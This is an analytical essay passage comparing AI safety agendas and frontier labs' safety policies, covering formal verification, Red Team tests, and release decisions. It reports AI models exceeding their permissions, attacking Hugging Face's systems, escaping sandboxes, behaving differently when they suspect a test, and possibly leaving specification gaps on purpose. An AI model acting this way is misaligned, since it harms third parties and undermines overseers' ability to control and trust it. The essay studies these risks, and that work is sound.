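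Ammann's programme page gives a further reason for dropping the physical trials. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than letting people chat with a general model. Progress had since falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A demonstration could still be useful, but it would come after the decisions it was meant to influence.

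In version 2 of the thesis, Ammann adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She doesn't say why, but Dalrymple does in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. In 2022, he had estimated that the research would take 5 to 10 years, though Connor Leahy of Conjecture told him it would take 30 to 60. Dalrymple still considers the work on schedule, but says the tools would have to be ready now to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

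His plan had also assumed that everyone with enough computing power would agree to use AI safely. He dropped that assumption after Reuters reported that China was trying to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He thinks China's leaders have much less reason to accept a slowdown if they can reasonably believe this effort will succeed, whether or not it does. He still thinks the original method is technically possible.

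The Reuters report came out at the end of 2025, so it can't be why ARIA stopped the competition that autumn. It may have had more influence on the changes in 2026.

Dalrymple now expects both rogue and well-behaved AI systems. He wants the well-behaved ones to use the tools to prove things to each other and cooperate in defending people. For example, they could prove that a factory's robots make only protective masks, which would help in an epidemic without anyone having to prove that a virus is harmless. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, but says he can't pass on his evidence that AI models are becoming wise. His account explains his change of mind better than it supports Ammann's thesis, which doesn't rely on AI becoming wise.

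### A firewall instead of a treaty

The two versions of the programme differ in what a single project has to show and in what the wider world has to do.

| | First plan, 2024 | Version 2, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One project | A certificate that the risk is below an agreed limit, and better performance than existing operations | A useful component with machine-checked proofs of its main properties |
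| The programme | A convincing demonstration in at least one field | "Credible proof points" by the end of 2027, and an open-source toolkit |
| The world | Powerful AI runs only behind gatekeepers | Society becomes more resilient as other people build on the tools |

Dalrymple's favourite idea for a first proof point was a verified firewall. Suppose a water company controls a pump over the internet instead of the dedicated wire it once used. The specification might require the pump to obey only commands from devices on an approved list. As with the grid certificate, anyone could repeat the check, and the pump obeying a single command from an unapproved device would show that something was wrong.

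This is easier to check than the earlier limit on a power grid's frequency. The engineers need an accurate description of what the program does on a particular processor, and people designed both the program and the processor. They don't have to estimate how often power stations fail. In her cybersecurity funding call of May 2026, Ammann argues that the ways to attack a system purely by sending it data are limited and can, in principle, be described completely.

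The criterion for the whole programme is harder to check, because nobody has defined "credible". The call lists what ARIA will consider, including how realistic the threat model (the list of attacks to defend against) is, how strong the proof is and how likely somebody is to use the result, but it gives no pass mark. The call describes adoption as the ultimate test, yet it is unclear whether a flawless firewall that no water company installs would count as a success.

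Resilience is even vaguer, and the thesis sets no baseline or target for it. A researcher could count successful attacks on water companies before and after they installed the firewall, but the number of attackers would also change, and some might switch to attacking electricity companies.

The programme also gave up its claim to make powerful AI itself safe. A good firewall protects the pump from both rogue AI and human hackers, but it doesn't stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. Within cybersecurity, the call leaves out phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Preventing all of them could reduce the total cost by less than that, because criminals could switch to other methods.

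In return, ARIA can now succeed without agreement among the world's governments. That is an advantage for a programme with about a year left, but it also means ARIA could fully meet its new criterion while the danger that prompted the programme got worse.

### What it took to verify seL4

Ammann's confidence that software can be verified comes largely from work that people did without modern AI. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the computer and keeps other programs apart. A flaw in it could let a bug in a video app compromise the whole machine.

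The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code always behaves as specified. This proof rules out errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, which can let an attacker take control. The team also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, so a program can't read or change another program's data without permission.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof has about 480,000. Writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took 11 more, not counting nine that the team spent on its proof tools. Ammann's call gives a total of about 27 person-years. The verified kernel was practical, needing only about 10 per cent more processor cycles to pass a message between programs than an unverified kernel of the same family.

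At a rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying an 87,000-line program would take about 96 person-years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because effort has tended to grow faster than program length.

AI might change this. In a 2025 benchmark cited in the call, AI models received 12,504 specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, three languages for writing verified software. Models have improved since then. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and much of the difficulty with a microkernel is deciding what the specification should be, as Fisher and colleagues also argue.

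### A helicopter under attack

Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, ran HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. HACMS used seL4 and other verified software to protect vehicles from hackers. People who worked on the programme wrote both detailed accounts of it, but a Red Team of professional hackers from outside the design teams carried out the tests.

The Red Team first attacked the original vehicles. It took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer. It also broke into the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

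The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it had none of the memory errors that attackers exploit, and that it ignored malformed messages and messages from unauthorised senders. The Red Team had the source code and six weeks to try, but could not break in by radio.

For the next, harder test, the engineers put an unverified camera program on each aircraft's mission computer, with seL4 separating it from the important software. The Red Team received full control of the camera's part of the system and had another six weeks. It could destroy the camera program, even in flight, but it couldn't get out of that part or disrupt the flight. In its final report, the Red Team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen". Hackers at the DEF CON conference in 2021 also failed to defeat the quadcopter, according to a seL4 mailing list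 post by Gernot (2021), which gives no details of what they tried.

It is hard to know how much of this success came from the proofs. The engineers also encrypted the quadcopter's messages, which would have stopped some of the original attacks even without proofs. Nobody built a third version with the same care but no formal methods. The camera test is the best evidence that the proofs helped, because the Red Team was attacking exactly the separation that the seL4 team had proved.

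CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns the code people write into instructions for a processor), provides similar evidence. In 2011, the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, his tests had found no errors in the verified part, but they had found errors in the corresponding part of every other compiler he tested.

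### Outside the proof

An attacker's best approach is therefore to look for what the proof leaves out. The quadcopter's proof left out attacks such as radio jamming and physical tampering. The designers also assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one to crash, so a thief with the operator's credentials could destroy the quadcopter and every theorem would still hold.

The helicopter had larger gaps in verification. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof, because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer had no direct contact with the outside world. They also had not verified most of the tool that assembled the final software.

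seL4 has gaps of its own. In the original paper, *seL4*, the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some handwritten low-level code were correct. It has since removed the compiler from this list by verifying its output. The confidentiality proof still doesn't cover timing channels, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. A program might, for instance, learn a secret by measuring how long another program takes to respond. Buyers also have to check which version they have, since seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* warns that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

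None of this work involved a limit on the probability of physical harm. The HACMS proofs covered how the helicopter's software handled commands and kept its parts separate, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air in a storm. The record of formal verification is therefore much better evidence for the new version of Safeguarded AI than for the old one.

### Results by late 2026

The programme has funded a lot of theory. Ammann's page lists 22 projects that together should produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models, specifications and certificates. In July, Dalrymple said a theory document of several hundred pages was due in September. Programmers had started on Kolm, a database that checks proofs while many users build them together, but outsiders had nothing to try yet. He expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme also ends.

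SAILS, a team working on applications, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and identified promising uses for Safeguarded AI. This work is useful preparation, but it did not produce a controller with a proof.

The cybersecurity call has £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams", which will build verified components, and one Red Team to attack them. ARIA planned to choose the first teams by 31 July 2026 and start work on 1 September. According to Ammann's page in November, ARIA was still going to announce the teams in the coming months. ARIA had also opened a second round, with decisions due on 30 November. As of late 2026, it does not appear to have published a verified component or a Red Team report from this call.

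The schedule is demanding. Each eight-week sprint has six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks and one for choosing the next target. ARIA expects teams of two to four people, with up to £200,000 per sprint for computing. Four people working for six weeks provide just under half a person-year of work. To verify a system as complex as seL4 in one sprint, they would have to work more than 20 times as fast as the seL4 team did, even if somebody else wrote the code.

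The attacks will also be shorter than in HACMS. The Red Team will have one week to attack three to five systems at once, though it can study them during the six weeks before. It will have help from AI, as real attackers will. A component that survives the week will have passed a useful test, but not one equivalent to six weeks of undivided attention.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Ammann wants AI agents to do most of the work, and she promises in her funding call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". She is more careful in her thesis, where she says that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She also leaves open whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

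The promise holds for the proof itself. Suppose an AI agent writes the water company's firewall, and a rare sequence of messages lets an unapproved device control the pump. No valid proof that the firewall meets the specification exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the agent submits. The company loses some time and money, but it doesn't install the firewall.

The checker might have a bug, however. Small checkers have less room for bugs, but AI agents will try enormous numbers of proofs, and an agent may find a false one that the checker accepts. The call therefore invites teams to verify the checkers too. A second checker written by other people would also help, unless they made the same mistake.

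A bigger problem is that the agent may help to write the specification. Suppose the specification allows only people on an approved list to control the pump, but doesn't set how quickly a change to the list must take effect. If the firewall reads the list only once each morning, a technician who loses his job at noon can operate the pump until the next morning, and the proof is still valid. The agent might leave this gap by accident or, if it is hostile, on purpose.

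People can catch such gaps if they know what to look for. One of the call's example projects, for a private network, explicitly includes attackers who keep their access after losing permission. Ammann is also funding tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions so that people can review specifications more thoroughly. But if those tools rely on the same AI model that wrote the specification, they may miss the same gaps it did.

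The firewall could also do something harmful that no rule forbids, such as leaking the approved list through tiny delays in its replies. The first plan's requirement of a unique solution was meant to prevent this. Dalrymple told Cognitive Revolution that narrowing the options to one solution might take about 50 tie-breaking rules, and that perhaps 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify that tightly. He didn't explain the basis for that estimate. A proof of a few key security properties rules out much less, since many different firewalls could satisfy them.

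If AI models become less steerable, the programme could keep what it has already proved. A firewall whose proof was properly checked in 2027 would still have that proof in 2030, whatever the models were like by then. But the water company would need a new proof every time it changed the software, and by then there might be few people left who could write one without AI.

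## The conditions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the general-purpose agents that the three agendas set out to replace or contain. Each company has published a policy in which it names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for models that have them. None of the companies proves that a model is safe before releasing it.

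The companies justify a release with something close to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument could include a theorem, but the companies rely mostly on test results and expert judgement.

### What a model has to satisfy

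Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a capability is "Critical", OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise that risk during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to deal with new laws, but kept the first as the foundation of its approach.

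Anthropic's conditions are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. A model crosses one of its four thresholds if it could:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on the model and give it access to sensitive systems; or
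- automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including research on AI itself.

At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the danger. It used to list the controls that each level of ability would require, but found such lists too rigid for future models. It accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument strong.

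For its own models, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against weapons misuse and to publish a risk report every three to six months that explains why the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate, and a new Claude model doesn't have to reach a fixed score.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one, a body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also calls for a review of the safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level.

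None of the companies states in these documents what would show that alignment had been solved. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes training models well, monitoring and restricting them in case the training fails, and combining the evidence into safety cases. Anthropic's most demanding recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. The developer would have to do this again for later models.

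OpenAI comes closest to describing an end state. *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses monitors that stop a model when it seems to be acting without permission. OpenAI wants its later models to behave so well that the monitors never have to step in. An engineer could count the alarms, but a count of zero might also mean that the monitors were missing unauthorized actions. OpenAI also expects the monitors to stop some legitimate work by mistake, so even a perfectly aligned model would set them off occasionally.

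### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra show how a company checks such conditions. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra had reached it.

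Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

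A few successes like these are enough to show that a model has an ability, but failures would not have ruled it out. It was therefore sensible for OpenAI to tighten its controls as soon as it could not rule the ability out.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, including against misuse. In a set of tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried twenty would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI relies on further layers, including classifiers that look for signs of abuse, to catch such people. It did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

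The other danger was that Astra would break the rules on its own. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into honeypots, which are traps that tempt a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 per cent of the tests in which it had instructions to develop attacks, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but as with the incident-free releases discussed earlier, a clean record can't rule out rare failures.

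OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It planned to release the model soon but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

The conditions affected training too. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training.

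### The successor that OpenAI held back

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done more than it was authorised to do.

OpenAI had praised the first Astra for this property at the start of the month, calling it the company's most aligned model to date. Its successor evidently showed too little of that good behaviour, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

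The decision shows that OpenAI's conditions can stop a release even when the company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. But outsiders can't tell from the word "reliably" whether the model broke its limits in 1 per cent of the tests or in 30 per cent, or how much better it needed to be. A checkable condition might be "The model exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks chosen by an outside tester."

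OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that took the bait in 56 per cent of the honeypot tests. The company can defend treating the two models differently, because it wants models that are better at hacking to meet a higher standard of alignment, and it says its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But if the standard rises with ability, others can check that OpenAI applied it fairly only if the company writes it down before testing.

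OpenAI could also train GPT-6.1 further and try again. It would then need new tests, because a model trained on the old ones may have learned only how to pass them.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic changed its condition for pausing, although no model had publicly failed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates the commitment to pause to the first version, in 2023. Such commitments were common at the time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies, all of which had conditions for halting development.

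On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

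In version 3.4, Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument for safety and delay as needed, for as long as it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety. It must then match their safeguards before continuing development.

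Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do nearly all of its research, but it can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. A rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop until it could reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.4, the first commitment doesn't apply because the rival is too close behind, and the second doesn't apply because the rival's safeguards are poor. Anthropic may continue, but it would have to acknowledge the risk, compare its safeguards with its competitors', and get the approval of its board and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board.

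Anthropic has a serious reason for the change, which is that a pause by one company might do little good if another released a similar model a few months later. But other companies can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will pause. The commitment to match careful competitors is meant to help with this, but it depends on companies being able to judge each other's safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either of the two situations applies.

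The old pledge was not fully checkable either, since Anthropic decided which risks were acceptable. But if the company had admitted that its safeguards were inadequate, anyone could have pointed out that the pledge required it to stop. Under the new policy, it can make that admission and carry on. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. That freedom may well matter in practice, but it is not a commitment that anyone could show Anthropic had broken.

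Anthropic made the change openly and publishes its old policies and a list of changes. Two weeks before version 3.0, it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### A threshold that moved and was then met

Anthropic has also revised the threshold for automated research twice since February. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would cross it. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

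Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and a year at double speed would bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity is different, because it might not double progress.

In July, Anthropic decided that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly gain from 9 to 3, but AI tools kept it at 9. Anthropic would not count this, even though the tools tripled the gain. Its reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement, and a steady trend may just continue. The revision suits that purpose, but it also means that AI could take over much of the research, and people could lose track of how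 it was done, without the threshold being reached.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and other data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

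A factor of 1.97 is too close to 2 to settle the question with data of this quality. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's broader estimate of the recent speed-up was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then reached two different conclusions about the threshold within two days. On 9 November, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the card that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from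 future models.

Both conclusions can be correct, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. It makes sense for Anthropic to allow forecasts, since benchmarks show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic has acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check unpublished forecasts, and Anthropic had METR leave forecasts about future models out of the published assessment.

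Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, more thorough alignment assessments, and comprehensive logs of its critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

One of Anthropic's plans for this threshold had an unusually clear test. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. The goal is much narrower than safety, since it covers only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic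 still has to fix the jailbreaks it finds.

### Who checks the company

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't properly judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, public or private, of any risk report. The trust must approve the reviewer, which can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a public review, the reviewer gets a nearly complete report and publishes comments on it, including on whether Anthropic was right to withhold information.

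In its review, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the threshold had been crossed, even though Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's text, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. That is plausible, but withholding the causes means the public has to trust METR on those points, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone. McCandlish also promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

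Reviewers outside the company can't stop a release under these rules. They can only make it more embarrassing.

### When a model suspects a test

The outline of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment partly with its experience of earlier models, a kind of evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra should make people cautious about. It also relies on behavioural tests, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

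The tests of Mythos 5.2 illustrate the problem. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) and gave it more than 1,800 tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

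The improvement may be real, but the overall score can't distinguish a model that has learned to stay inside the sandbox from one that breaks out only when it thinks the task is genuine. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model breaks out 20 per cent of the time when it thinks the task is genuine, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 85 per cent of the tasks, it will break out in 0.15 × 20 = 3 per cent of them. If it is suspicious only 10 per cent of the time in ordinary use, it will break out in 18 per cent of similar situations there.

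Researchers could compare the tasks in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, though a model might be suspicious without mentioning it. They could also try to suppress the suspicion by altering the model's internal activity. This may call for some caution, because the models in the LawZero experiment described earlier could detect when researchers had disturbed them.

Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes it harder to predict how a model will behave in the real world, so it also uses evidence from monitoring during training, reviews of how its staff use the model, outside testing, and interpretability research, which examines what happens inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Using several methods is reasonable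 because they don't all fail in the same way. Ordinary use could still reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, although the model might have done some harm by then.

OpenAI similarly cautions that its honeypot results describe behaviour under test conditions without cyber safeguards, not normal use. It also runs monitors after release, but says these can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

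A model can also cause trouble by wrongly believing it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Partly because of incidents like these, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

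Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. It came across those transcripts while collecting material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. That scan found no other cases as serious, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models.

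## What each agenda needs from governments and competitors

OpenAI built the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so even perfect guardrails on all of Hugging Face's own models would not have prevented the attack. The three agendas face the same problem on a larger scale, because a laboratory that makes its own systems safe can still be harmed by a dangerous system that somebody else built. Each agenda therefore needs others to act, for example by installing its tools, paying for its training runs or no longer building the alternative.

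### Scientist AI: customers, public money and a treaty

LawZero can guard other companies' agents only if those companies let it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies are much more likely to adopt a guardrail than a new kind of agent, since they already run monitors and could add one more. Wiblin suggested that independence could be a selling point. Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and a model trained in a very different way would at least provide an independent check.

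Companies would also have to keep the guardrail on during tests. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so a guardrail that ran only when customers used the model would not have prevented them.

LawZero's second need is money, because it can't afford to train a full-scale model. Bengio would like a group of governments to fund the most advanced systems and have the final say over them, even if companies do some of the work. If ten governments shared control, one that turned authoritarian could not easily seize it alone. Ideally, the group would start with democracies and later include the rest of the world. Countries such as Canada can't outspend the American companies, but a safer method would give them something to bargain with.

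Wiblin objected that the ten governments, which, unlike companies, have armies, might together oppress everyone else, or that their leaders might turn on their own citizens. Bengio answered that the treaty must state the mission and each country's commitments clearly, but he didn't claim this would guarantee success. The objection seems serious, because stating the mission clearly doesn't restrain a government that no longer cares about it. Bengio said that the similar hopes behind the United Nations may never have been fulfilled.

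The third need is protection from misuse, which Bengio's guarantee does not cover. Someone could remove the guardrail or tell an agent to fend for itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to take power is probably a more likely disaster than people losing control of AI. In the simplest treaty he proposes, countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others.

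Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Inspectors with access to a data centre might confirm that a developer used an approved training method, and sharing could be checked if it meant a fixed percentage of revenue. The second promise is harder to check because Bengio includes economic domination in it, and it is unclear whether a country whose AI companies simply outsell everyone else's has broken it. He says that countries that don't trust each other, such as the United States and China, would need reliable ways to verify a treaty, and that too few people are developing these methods.

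### Cognitive emulation: a ban on the competition

Critics said that Conjecture's systems would lose to ordinary AI, and people linked to Conjecture agreed. In a footnote to *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) wrote that cognitive emulation and similar designs cannot compete with black-box systems that get more computation. Miotti worked at Conjecture at the time. The paper proposed removing that competition.

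MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a cap, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member governments would order cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons, to stop any run above the cap. Members would also keep a directory of specialised chips and block exports to countries that refused to join. The paper cites an estimate that in 2023 fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

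Inside MAGIC, researchers would try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models, then slowly make them more capable. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), adds that innovation would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts had determined that it was safe and beneficial. Neither proposal explains what such a proof would contain, so a government that joined MAGIC would have no way to tell whether the researchers had succeeded.

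If developers each year need only a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same level of ability, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years to have the same effect. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend lowering the cap over time, but many more organisations can afford a training run of that smaller size, so there would be more of them to watch. A ban on training above the cap also wouldn't cover existing models, such as the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained using about 38 times the proposed cap and released in 2024 for anyone to download.

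Leaked safety research might make AI more dangerous. A method that gets the same ability out of a smaller black box could also make the largest ones far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries. They accept that this secrecy could slow safety research. Citing Bengio, they also suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative to a single site.

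They explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this. Later proposals do more to persuade them. In *The Compendium* (2024), Leahy, Alfour and others explain to non-technical readers why they expect the race to end in extinction unless people intervene. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) asks governments to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years, partly by prohibiting AI systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. That would make Conjecture's engineering goal a legal duty, and regulators would need a test of boundedness, which Conjecture never supplied.

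### Safeguarded AI: who decides how much risk is acceptable

Safeguarded AI needs much less from governments than its first version did, because Ammann no longer relies on a worldwide agreement about gatekeepers. Under the earlier plan, one country that ignored the gatekeeper rule could have undone the protection for everyone. A water company that installs a verified firewall gains some protection even if no other company does.

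Both versions need someone to set the limits, because a proof that the risk of a blackout is below one in a million doesn't establish whether one in a million is low enough. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate over such limits. She is also interested in mathematical rules for reaching a compromise, including when people's preferences are only partly known.

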